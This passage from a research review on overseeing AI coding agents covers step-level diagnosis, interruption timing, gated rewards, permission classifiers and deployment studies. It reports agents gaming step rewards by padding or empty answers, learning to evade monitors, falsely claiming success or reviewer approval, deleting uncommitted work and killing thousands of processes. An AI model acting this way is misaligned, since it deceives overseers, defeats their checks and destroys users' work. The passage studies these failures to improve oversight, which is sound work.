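Returning the agent to a bad turn without a diagnosis barely helped, which suggests that the content of the diagnosis matters a lot. On tasks that the agent had solved the first time, 88.4% of supervised attempts passed, compared with 75.0% of ordinary reruns. Supervision helped most when the agent had skipped validation or missed relevant files, and less when it had misused a software library or drifted from the goal.

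*FLARE* also claims a fivefold saving in tokens, because one supervised attempt solved slightly more tasks than five reruns and the agent wrote 12,517 tokens instead of 66,711. The larger figure includes the original failed attempt. One rerun plus the failed attempt took 22,738 tokens, so each further rerun must have added about 11,000 on average. A supervised attempt was therefore slightly longer than an ordinary one, and the saving comes from needing one attempt instead of five. Neither figure includes the supervisor's own output, which would reduce the saving.

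### Turning the diagnosis into a reward

The same labels become a training reward. For turn $t$, *FLARE* defines

$$r_t=\begin{cases}\omega^{\text{risk}}_t\,\eta^{\text{pos}}_t\,\eta^{\text{act}}_t & \text{if the turn is safe}\\ -\,\omega^{\text{risk}}_t\,\omega^{\text{err}}_t\,\eta^{\text{pos}}_t\,\eta^{\text{act}}_t\,\eta^{\text{rec}}_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two $\omega$ weights come from restarting recorded sessions at labelled turns. They measure how much the success or failure rate for each severity and error type differs from the average. The $\eta$ factors give more weight to later turns and recurring errors, and less to frequently repeated actions. For example, an error's third occurrence counts four times as much as a first occurrence at the same turn.

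The training program averages these rewards over the session and adds 1 if the tests pass. Under GRPO, diagnosing individual turns therefore helps to rank sessions but does not assign credit within them. SWE-TRACE's formula guarantees that a passing session earns more than a failing one, but this sum does not. Like other scores derived from outcomes, the reward can inherit flaws in the tests.

With this reward, the trained agent solved 60.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 57.4% with pass-or-fail rewards. The average gain over four benchmarks was 3.5 points. An agent trained on 3,000 of 18,000 recorded sessions, chosen using the score, averaged 34.4% on the four benchmarks, compared with 30.2% when a rubric critic chose the examples and 28.9% when they were chosen at random. The average fell to 31.5% without the score's severity weight and to 31.9% without its error-type weight. The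 other three factors mattered less.

Random selection is a weak baseline because about 65% of the recorded sessions had failed. *FLARE* does not compare against the simpler rule of choosing at random among the sessions that passed, so it is unclear how much the diagnoses added beyond the test results.

Other methods train on the agent's response to feedback. *OPRD* (2026) trains an agent that receives no reminders to behave like a teacher model that does. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), an advisor with privileged evidence about the solution intervenes while the agent produces training sessions, but the saved trajectories contain only the agent's responses.

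### Supervising agents that stop too early

*K2-Horizon* reports that coding sessions often fail because the agent stops at the wrong point, not because it makes no progress. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) automated the supervision of agents that stop at the wrong point when writing tests. An agent asked to test a Java class may cover the easy code and say it has finished, leaving most of the complicated branches untested.

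After each run, SCATE's supervisor chooses whether to run the agent again with the ordinary prompt, run it again with a tool that lists untested paths through the code, or stop. The supervisor is a linear formula that uses the size and complexity of the class and its current coverage, meaning the share of the code that the tests execute. It learns from the reward

$$r=\begin{cases}g\,m-\text{cost} & \text{if coverage rises}\\ -\text{cost}-0.5 & \text{if it does not}\\ 0 & \text{if the supervisor stops}\end{cases}$$

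where $g$ is the share of the remaining gap that the run closed, averaged over lines and branches, and $m$ is larger when the newly covered code is complex. The cost is in dollars. Raising both kinds of coverage from 90% to 95% gives $g=0.5$, because the run closed half of the gap.

Gu and colleagues trained the supervisor on 40 classes and tested it on 80 others, with Google's Gemini CLI as the agent:

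| Setup | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Cost per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 43.8% | $0.08 |
| Eight runs, ordinary prompt | 77.3% | 70.2% | $0.80 |
| Eight runs, always with the analysis tool | 74.7% | 67.5% | $0.57 |
| SCATE, 7.9 runs on average | 82.8% | 74.7% | $0.69 |

SCATE's reported line coverage is 32.3 points higher than that of a single run. Making the agent continue accounts for 26.8 points of that gain, and the supervisor's choices account for at most 5.5. Part of those 5.5 points may instead come from SCATE discarding new tests that fail or reduce coverage. When the researchers planted small errors in the code, SCATE's tests caught 64.7% of them, compared with 59.6% for eight ordinary runs.

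Always providing the analysis tool was slightly worse than never providing it. SCATE relied almost entirely on the ordinary prompt in the first two runs and later used the tool mainly for large, complex classes. With Claude Code, a stronger agent, SCATE stopped after 2.1 runs on average and raised line coverage from 84.3% to 90.3%. The baseline was again a single run, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of supervision from the effect of a second attempt.

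### Feedback that misses the cause

SCATE could direct the agent to specific untested code. *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026) tested the opposite situation, where a person saw only the finished product. An agent wrote Blender programs that placed a house, trees and cars in a 3D scene. The person judged from the rendered image whether all the objects were there, stood on the ground, had plausible sizes and did not overlap. The agent received these comments and tried again, and it could reuse functions that had worked.

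Three groups received increasingly detailed instructions. None of the groups produced a fully successful scene in its ten runs, and every run failed the overlap criterion. In one sequence, the agent included the ground in its collision checks. Every tree and car has to touch the ground, so the program rejected every position until it ran out of time. The person reported that the trees and cars were missing. The agent then removed the check for collisions with the house, and the objects overlapped. After the person commented on the overlap, the agent made the code check against everything again, and the objects disappeared.

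The person judged every result correctly, but the comments described symptoms. Several different mistakes in the code can produce the same image, so an accurate judgement of the image does not identify the mistake. The signal density was therefore low, and more comments of this kind could have the same problem.

When Wang and Wang added a single instruction to leave the ground out of the collision checks, the agent succeeded within three cycles in all three tests. The three failing groups had only two cycles each. The added instruction also contained the solution, so the result doesn't show that a person with access to the code would have found it. In the most detailed group, the original instructions had told the agent to check against all objects, which helped cause the failure. The study used one evaluator and one family of models.

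The researchers suggest, but didn't test, showing people some intermediate information, such as timeouts and repeated collisions, so they can diagnose faults without reading all the code. Coding agents that repair bugs usually have error messages and test output to work from, so the gap may be smaller for them.

### When to interrupt and how much to say

Advice given on a fixed schedule can be wrong or late. In one session from Liu and colleagues, an advisor that commented every five turns told the agent to keep searching just after it had opened the faulty code. Five turns later the advisor suggested a repair, but the agent had already decided to submit. *Cadence* (2026) therefore lets a monitoring model choose when to inspect the session, so that it can intervene less after small lapses and more when the agent keeps repeating a failed repair.

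Even people find it hard to decide when to intervene. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators applied the same written criteria to all 56 actions of one coding session. The researchers used only the labels from a second round and cited the need for that round as a sign that the task was hard to specify. Language models tend to interrupt too soon. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), models acting as teachers often interrupted students who would have reached the right answer alone, while human teachers waited longer. Teachers interrupted less when they had full information.

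In Vasudev and colleagues' question-answering trial, interruptions in the first two steps caused nearly all the harm. By contrast, in all 244 cases where LIVEPLAN rescued a task, its first intervention came in the first third of the session. This doesn't show that early advice works better than late advice, because LIVEPLAN's rules fired at least once in most sessions.

More specific advice is better only if it is correct. SAGE's plans gave exact files and code, and one plan directed the agent to a file that did not exist. The agents were usually weaker than the advisor and tended to follow such instructions faithfully. LIVEPLAN recommends only the next step, which limits how long one mistake can mislead the agent. Good advice can also fail if the agent doesn't act on it. Liu and colleagues attributed nearly all of LIVEPLAN's broken successes to agents not acting on good advice. Nanda and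 colleagues sampled sessions at Meta that did not recover after an intervention and found that the agent had ignored the guidance in 37% of them.

### The cost of a wrong interruption

Vasudev and colleagues give a simple formula for whether interruptions help overall. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails without them, $r$ the share of those failures that they rescue, and $d$ the share of successes that they break. The success rate changes by

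$$\Delta=p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

so interrupting helps only if $p>d/(r+d)$. Their critic was good at predicting failure, with an AUC of 0.94, yet it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success on the questions by at least 25 points. On household tasks, a 50-task pilot with a weaker agent gave $r\approx12\%$ and $d\approx56\%$, so interruptions should help only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. It failed 89%, and in the full test the best statistically significant gain was 2.8 points.

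The formula also applies to the coding trial. With MiniMax-M2.5, the five-turn advisor rescued about 18% of failures and broke about 12% of successes, so the break-even failure rate is roughly 41%. The agent failed 47% of the tasks, so the advice helped slightly. If the same rates held on SWE-bench Verified, where this agent fails 26% of tasks, the advice would lower its score by about 4.5 points.

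The margin for error therefore shrinks as agents improve. If an agent already solves 96% of its tasks, a supervisor that rescues 18% of the failures must break fewer than 0.8% of the successes to help overall. Stronger agents may not be easier to interrupt safely. In the *Opera* (2026) experiments, they rescued more tasks with a critic's feedback than weaker agents did, but also failed more often on tasks they would otherwise have solved.

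Supervisors can set a limit on false alarms in advance by calibrating a monitor on recorded sessions. *Learn then Bet* (2026) did this for a small coding agent and saved 34% of its tokens with a false-positive rate of 13.6%. Supervisors can also avoid disrupting any attempt by letting several finish and choosing the best. In the question-answering trial, perfect selection between two attempts would have gained 7 to 11 points, while interrupting only the attempts that were going to fail would have gained 4 to 8. FLARE's results were more favourable to intervention, since one supervised attempt did slightly better than the best of five reruns. Its supervisor explained what was wrong, whereas the standard critic in the question-answering trial only warned of failure or undid the last action.

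These calculations count only solved tasks, so blocking the destructive command at turn 30 would not in itself improve a monitor's score. If blocking it had made the repair fail, the formula would count the block as harmful.

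## Experiments on agents that learn to game step rewards

Adding up step scores can give an agent a reason to take more or fewer steps than the task needs. Suppose the agent in the bug repair earns 1 if the tests pass, plus 0.05 for every turn that a judge considers careful, such as running the tests. An agent that takes 20 careful turns and passes half the time earns 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 on average. One that runs the tests 80 times and never repairs anything earns 4.0. The judge may be right about every turn, because running the tests is good practice, but each turn adds 0.05 whether or not it helps. If most scores were negative, the agent would do best by stopping early.

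A dense reward also gives the agent more opportunities to exploit the judge's mistakes. An error in the final verdict can raise the reward once per session, but when step scores are simply added up, an error in a step score raises it each time the agent repeats the step. Rewarding changes in a potential, as Cui and colleagues do, removes the gain from repetition, and so does training each step separately, as MONA does.

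### Early failures in mathematics

The first well-known reports came from work on reasoning models in 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave three reasons for not training with process reward models. First, a single step of general reasoning is hard to define. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek's researchers still found such models good at ranking finished answers, and they cautioned that their failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

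The first two reasons are weaker for coding agents because their turns are natural steps and tests can partly measure their progress. The third applies to any learned judge.

A few months later, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attributed reward gaming to the practice of summing step scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using step scores from a process reward model trained on OpenAI's human labels. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to write remarks about how to approach a problem, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it might make errors. Adding correct-answer rewards for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

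Their remedy was to score a solution by its weakest step. If $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are the step scores and step $w$ has the lowest, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the weakest one therefore gets the weakest step's score, and later steps get nothing. A hypothetical solution with two easy steps and one hard step shows what this changes:

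| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.4 |
| Complete, with three empty remarks added | 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.9 | 0.82 | 0.4 |
| Stops before the hard step | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Padding raises the sum and the average of the step rewards but not the minimum. But the minimum more than doubles if the model leaves out the hard step.

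When trained with weakest-step scores alone, the model improved steadily at first, but around training step 270 its accuracy fell sharply while its process reward rose. It had begun to exploit the reward by answering with "Thank you" or with nothing. The process reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave harmless remarks high scores even when they were the whole answer.

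Before that point, the method had matched the accuracy of training on final answers in about 30% as many steps. The paper reports a best average of 49.3% for the method, against 48.3% for training on final answers, but the five benchmark scores it lists average 48.3% in both cases. Combining weakest-step scores with answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, though the combination also did best with two other base models, by smaller margins.

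### What later work found

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that training on step scores alone is fragile, even when the scores are not added together. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems using two public process reward models. For the one from Qwen, they used the score of the weakest step as the reward. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

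The other process reward model, from Skywork, estimates the chance of success, and the researchers used only its score for the last step as the reward. The reward rose above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4%. On new problems, rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward. The test was harsh because the model could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little chance to earn reward by solving them correctly.

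Tiwari and colleagues had also searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. These strings quadrupled the scores from the small Skywork model but lowered the scores from Qwen's model, so it looked robust until the researchers trained against it.

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one model trained only on step scores collapsed after about 30 iterations and gave empty replies. Another put its whole solution into a single long step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates process reward models as easier to exploit with wordy, empty steps than models that score whole answers. Scoring models differ in their weaknesses, though. Of the five tested in *EST-PRM* (2026), two were most sensitive to added steps and two others to the position of steps. The claim that agents inevitably learn to game step rewards is therefore better supported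 for training on step scores alone than for training that also checks answers.

### Agents that repair code

A small student experiment at Stanford shows how an agent can learn to game step rewards in code repair. A fixed 7-billion-parameter language model wrote the code, and a controller with about 7,000 parameters chose among eight actions, such as editing, running the tests or stopping. The controller earned a reward of 1 for stopping when the tests passed. In one version it also received bonuses for good practice, such as 0.02 for testing after an edit. Writing a test that exposed a bug earned 0.10, so ten such tests were worth as much as solving the task.

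With the bonuses, all five training runs ended with a controller that solved none of the 29 held-out problems. A controller trained with a small penalty for computation instead of the bonuses solved about 78%. The controller trained with bonuses ran the tests in 31% of its steps, compared with 8% for the other controller, and stopped in 4%, compared with 19%. Its sessions were nearly three times as long. Four of the five runs had performed well early in training, so those controllers had learned the task before they learned to collect bonuses. The experiment shows that such a collapse is possible, but it doesn't establish that collapse is common, because it tested only one set of bonuses and the controller was not given the code itself.

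The same thing happened to a language model that worked on real repositories. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter agent for at most 15 turns per session. Each turn could earn up to 0.4 for correct formatting and successful tool use. The final reward was −2 for never submitting, −1 for submitting no change, 0 for a change that failed the tests and 10 for one that passed. With the maximum reward for each turn, the totals are:

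| Session | Final reward | Step rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 turns, never submits | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 turns, submits a change that fails | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 turns, submits a change that passes | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Submitting a passing change earned by far the largest reward, but the agent solved only 0.2% of tasks, so it almost never received that reward. After 100 training steps, the share of sessions in which it submitted anything had fallen from 47.6% to 1.4%. In many sessions, it repeated a text search until it ran out of turns. Submitting a failing change on the last turn would have earned 6, so the agent had not found the best way to exploit the reward.

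The 2026 evidence from more capable agents is less direct. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a process reward of fixed weight. The agent overused good habits such as inspecting its work, and 44.1% of its sessions were cut off before it finished, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone. In *GRACE-DS* (2026), telling data-science agents to maximize their process reward barely raised it and lowered their results on hidden tests. Because those agents were only instructed to maximize the reward and not trained on it, the experiment shows only that the process reward can rise while results get worse.

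Dense rewards give an agent more scores to exploit, but an agent can also game a sparse reward if a learned model provides it. *SWE-World* (2026) replaced the real tests for a coding agent with a model that judged its finished work. One version of this judge passed too much bad work, and the agent soon learned to submit short, invalid solutions.

### Counting steps only when the result is good

Gated rewards count step scores only if the session reaches some required result. If $R$ is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, and $S$ is the score for the process, the simplest version is

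$$R_{\text{gated}}=R+\mathbf 1[R=1]\,S$$

where $\mathbf 1[R=1]$ is 1 if the session passes and 0 otherwise. A failing session earns nothing, however good its steps look.

*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that reason about a short programming problem and then write a solution. When a judge's score for the reasoning was added directly to the test result, the reasoning score came close to its maximum within 50 training steps while coding performance stagnated. With the gate, the reasoning score rose slowly and coding performance kept improving. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.5% across several benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained without the reasoning score. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, did worse than the strict one.

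*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, also found that gating stopped an agent from raising its reward by performing worse. Gating can improve tool use too. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a judge model to look up evidence, and rewarded its searches only when its final judgement was correct. The judge searched too much without this gate and too little with outcome rewards alone.

The gate removes the incentive to pad failing sessions but not passing ones. In the first example, an agent that passes after 20 careful turns earns 2.0 with or without the gate. If it runs the tests 60 more times before submitting, it earns 5.0. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the whole reasoning process one score between 0 and 1.

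With gating, GRPO can also learn from groups in which every session passes, because the process scores still differ. But in those groups the judge alone determines which sessions training reinforces, however small the differences between its scores.

The opposite problem arises on tasks the agent never solves. The gate stays closed, so neither the step scores nor the outcome provides a training signal. *What Broke & Why* recommends first training on examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks.

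Sun and colleagues used an easier gate, which opened whenever the agent submitted any change to the code, even one that failed the tests. After 75 training steps, the agent submitted in 93.8% of sessions but had changed the code in only 22.4%. In about 71% of sessions, it submitted without changing the code, which was still penalized less than not submitting. The share of tasks solved remained at 0.2%. A gate that required passing tests improved these completion figures more slowly.

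Gated rewards worked only about as well as plain GRPO for the larger coding agent that Cui and colleagues trained. The gate may prevent a collapse without adding much useful information.

### Keeping the outcome dominant

Developers can also cap the total reward from step scores. *BoT-GRPO* (2026), which trained models to write web components, recommends bounded step rewards that correlate with success and a larger reward for the overall result. If each of at most $T$ turns earns between 0 and $b$, and passing earns 1, then every passing session scores higher than every failing one as long as $Tb<1$. With a limit of 200 turns, $b$ must be below 0.005.

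This guarantee compares individual sessions, but training maximizes the average reward. Suppose the step scores can total at most 0.3. An agent that passes 50% of the time and collects 0.05 from its steps earns 0.55 on average. If it passes 40% of the time but collects the full 0.3, it earns 0.70. Training could therefore still make the agent solve fewer tasks. Like SWE-TRACE's formula, the limit provides no protection when every session fails.

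Another option is to reduce the weight of the step scores as training proceeds. The video-editing experiment lowered it to zero between updates 20 and 30. This mitigated the reward hacking, since padding earns nothing once the weight is zero, and kept the good habits from early training. But the right timing depends on the experiment. In the Stanford project, performance peaked around update 9 and most runs had collapsed by update 19, so the same schedule would have started too late.

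### Re-checking the judge

In several of these experiments, step rewards rose while outcomes stagnated or worsened. A judge that was accurate before training may not stay accurate, because the agent's behaviour changes and training favours whatever the judge overrates. Developers can check for this by regularly comparing the judge's scores with new test results.

These checks have to be frequent. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards. Long, repetitive solutions first appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. A check every 50 steps could have missed these solutions before the collapse. Checking the answers didn't help at first either, because the repetitive solutions were still counted as correct.

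If the scores have drifted, the developers can retrain the judge. PRIME, described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), derives its process rewards from outcome labels and the model's own attempts. This can keep the scores relevant to the current model, but any flaws in the outcome labels carry over to the scores. The branching experiments that Zhang describes are a stricter check. Of the 42 credit-assignment methods in Zhang's detailed audit, 32 address settings where intermediate steps are hard to verify, so such checks are widely needed.

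Summing step rewards lets an agent earn more by adding unnecessary steps, even if the judge is perfectly calibrated. The judge could correctly approve each of 80 test runs, and the agent would still earn 4.0 without repairing anything. Re-checking can correct bad scores, but the training method must also combine scores in a way that doesn't reward padding.

### Training on a signal or reserving it

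A developer with a good process signal can train on it or keep it for oversight. The main argument for training on it is that rewarding only outcomes leaves bad behaviour uncorrected. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests can verify a patch but not whether the agent produced it legitimately. The researchers closed known loopholes before training but found this insufficient, because improving agents can discover shortcuts that people did not anticipate. So they also monitored the agent's behaviour. In the bug repair, an agent that never loses reward for wiping a colleague's work has no reason to stop doing it. Process signals can also speed up learning, as the mathematics experiments showed.

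The argument for keeping the signal out of training is that training on it can destroy its value as an independent check. Someone who saw only the process rewards of Tiwari and colleagues' model would have concluded that its reasoning was nearly perfect.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this trade-off with a 4-billion-parameter model in three settings, including coding. They intervened in training when a monitor detected reward hacking, for example with a penalty, and repeated each experiment ten times. Interventions that gave the model a stronger signal suppressed more hacking, but the model also learned to evade the monitor more often. They also cite evidence that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

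A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it worked during training. Artificial monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Random errors gave the model no pattern to learn. In some cases, better-designed interventions reduced hacking to its level before training, so training against a monitor can work. These monitors judged only single responses. If a monitor judged the turns of a long session, the agent would have more opportunities to learn the monitor's errors.

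Whether to train on a signal should depend partly on how easily the agent can influence it without improving its behaviour. A harness can check directly whether files outside the task have disappeared, so a penalty based on that check is fairly safe to train on. A judge's opinion that a command looks responsible is easier to exploit and more valuable if kept out of training. Developers can train with one judge and reserve another, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes.

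A reserved monitor also loses some independence whenever developers act on its verdicts. If they use it to choose among eight versions of an agent, the choice carries at most three bits of information about which behavior the monitor scores well. Training on a yes-or-no score for each of 80 turns could carry up to 80 bits in a single session. Occasional choices should therefore reduce the monitor's independence far less than training does, but the loss grows if developers keep adjusting the agent until the monitor stops raising alarms.

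## Records from deployed coding agents

Researchers who run an experiment decide what the supervisor sees, and they usually know which sessions went wrong. In everyday use nobody has that knowledge, and the supervisor is often the person who gave the agent its task. Several companies and research groups have recorded how this oversight works, sometimes over millions of sessions.

### Users who approve more and interrupt more

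Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At that time, Claude Code asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turned these requests off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 did so in over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of exchanges compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. An exchange is everything the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop, which can include many actions. Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving every action, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

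That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Some users may have turned off a default they found annoying, and experienced users may bring harder tasks that need more input. Many interruptions are also unrelated to mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. If those proportions held for experienced users, they would be supplying context or corrections mid-run in only about 3% of exchanges.

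The median exchange lasted about 45 seconds, so a supervisor has little time to react during most exchanges. But the 99.9th-percentile duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the public sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, however, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of exchanges, while users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The two studies covered different users and may have counted questions differently, so it remains unclear how often agents ask when they should.

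Interruptions were rare in both studies. In the public sessions, users interrupted the agent about a tenth as often as they objected after it had stopped, so most of their corrections came too late to prevent a harmful action.

### Why approving each step fails

Anthropic also examined actions taken by other companies' agents that run on its models. Some human involvement was visible for 87% of actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. According to Anthropic, the drop is likely because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

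Coding agents take many steps even in ordinary use. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot traffic from June 2026 containing 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls. Sessions averaged about 59 calls, so a user who had to approve each resulting action could face dozens of requests per session.

People faced with many permission requests approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. By then, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

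A 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study through a research vendor. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study concerned approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, judged the same commands:

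| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Early in a session, testers blocked about 17%, but after 50 or more requests they blocked about 5%. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

These numbers give a rough idea of how much information a manual approval contains. If people approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by

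$$\frac{0.864}{0.97}\approx 0.89$$

Odds of 1 to 1,000 before the approval therefore become 0.89 to 1,000 after it. Someone who checks every step this way makes many judgements, but the signal density is close to zero.

The trial probably underestimates how well careful engineers perform, because the testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the comparison to justify making auto mode the default, though it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The artificial conditions are less likely to explain the decline over a session, because they were the same early and late.

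### What developers do instead

Usage data show what people click but not what they are trying to achieve. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Much of the oversight they described happened before the agent started work. Developers wrote standing instructions and set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also drafted plans with the agent and split large tasks into small ones they could test separately.

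Few of the developers watched the agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting the agent at that point was unreliable, and one developer described having to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the tasks were small.

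Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished work. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that person to know how the code worked. For prototypes, some developers let the agent run almost unchecked. Between these extremes, developers used shortcuts, such as assuming the agent had followed its plan, taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the summaries and changes for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the technology was unfamiliar. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

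Some of these shortcuts are risky. In METR's study, maintainers would have declined about half of the patches that passed the tests. Reading a plan is a sensible use of limited attention, and people seem to take it seriously, judging by the 39% rejection rate, but a good plan helps only if the agent follows it.

All 17 developers used agents heavily, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly delegated small tasks, so the interviews provide little evidence about how people supervise an agent that works for hours.

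### Complaints as a record of failure

Session logs provide a larger record of what goes wrong. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat. They used a language model to flag episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, which produced 16,118 episodes. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

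In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 27% it misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it misreported its own work, for example by claiming that a failed upload had succeeded. (An episode could fall into several categories.) In about 90%, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. Damage to the code or other systems was usually easy to reverse, but in 11 episodes it was not. In most of those, the agent did more than the developer had authorized. In one example, which resembles the command at turn 30 of the bug repair, the agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted uncommitted work.

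Tang and colleagues could see how an episode was resolved in only 9% of cases. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. They conclude that safety currently depends on developers paying attention. The 91% is hard to interpret, however, because they counted an episode only if a developer objected, which would normally exclude mistakes that an agent noticed and repaired before anyone complained.

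The rate of such episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while a growing share of them involved broken instructions or misreported work. The falling rate could mean that agents improved, or that users checked less. Findings from Baumann and colleagues are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in changes written almost entirely by the agent, compared with 0.12 in changes written by people. Yet users in their sessions objected about equally often whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the code.

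Researchers can also search sessions for misconduct that no user mentioned. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce reviewed 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In some cases, the agent falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved its work. A similar share of sessions contained severe attempts to evade monitoring.

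### Automatic checks before an action runs

Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a language model that checks actions before they run. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan as of November 2026. The figures on manual approval therefore describe a workflow that is no longer the default.

Read-only actions, such as reading a file, run without a check. So do edits inside the project, which users can review and undo through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs on the side of blocking. It reasons about the action at length and decides again only if the first decision is to block.

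The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to accept a bad action as justified, or the output of commands, which might contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on a set of real overeager actions, meaning ones that went beyond what the user had authorized.

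When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to decide. In one incident inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent's commands before they ran. The agent had tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

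OpenAI built a similar reviewer for its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works inside a sandbox and needs permission from the reviewer, a second agent, to do anything outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 internal actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. In four of those cases the agent found a safer alternative, and in three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

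The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented overeager actions in a test. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and isn't designed to detect a model that hides its intentions.

The destructive command at turn 30 of the bug repair is the kind of action that auto mode is meant to stop. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier receives the repository's current status, which shows what would be lost. Whether such a command would reach Codex's reviewer depends on whether the colleague's files are outside the sandbox.

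### Error rates over a session

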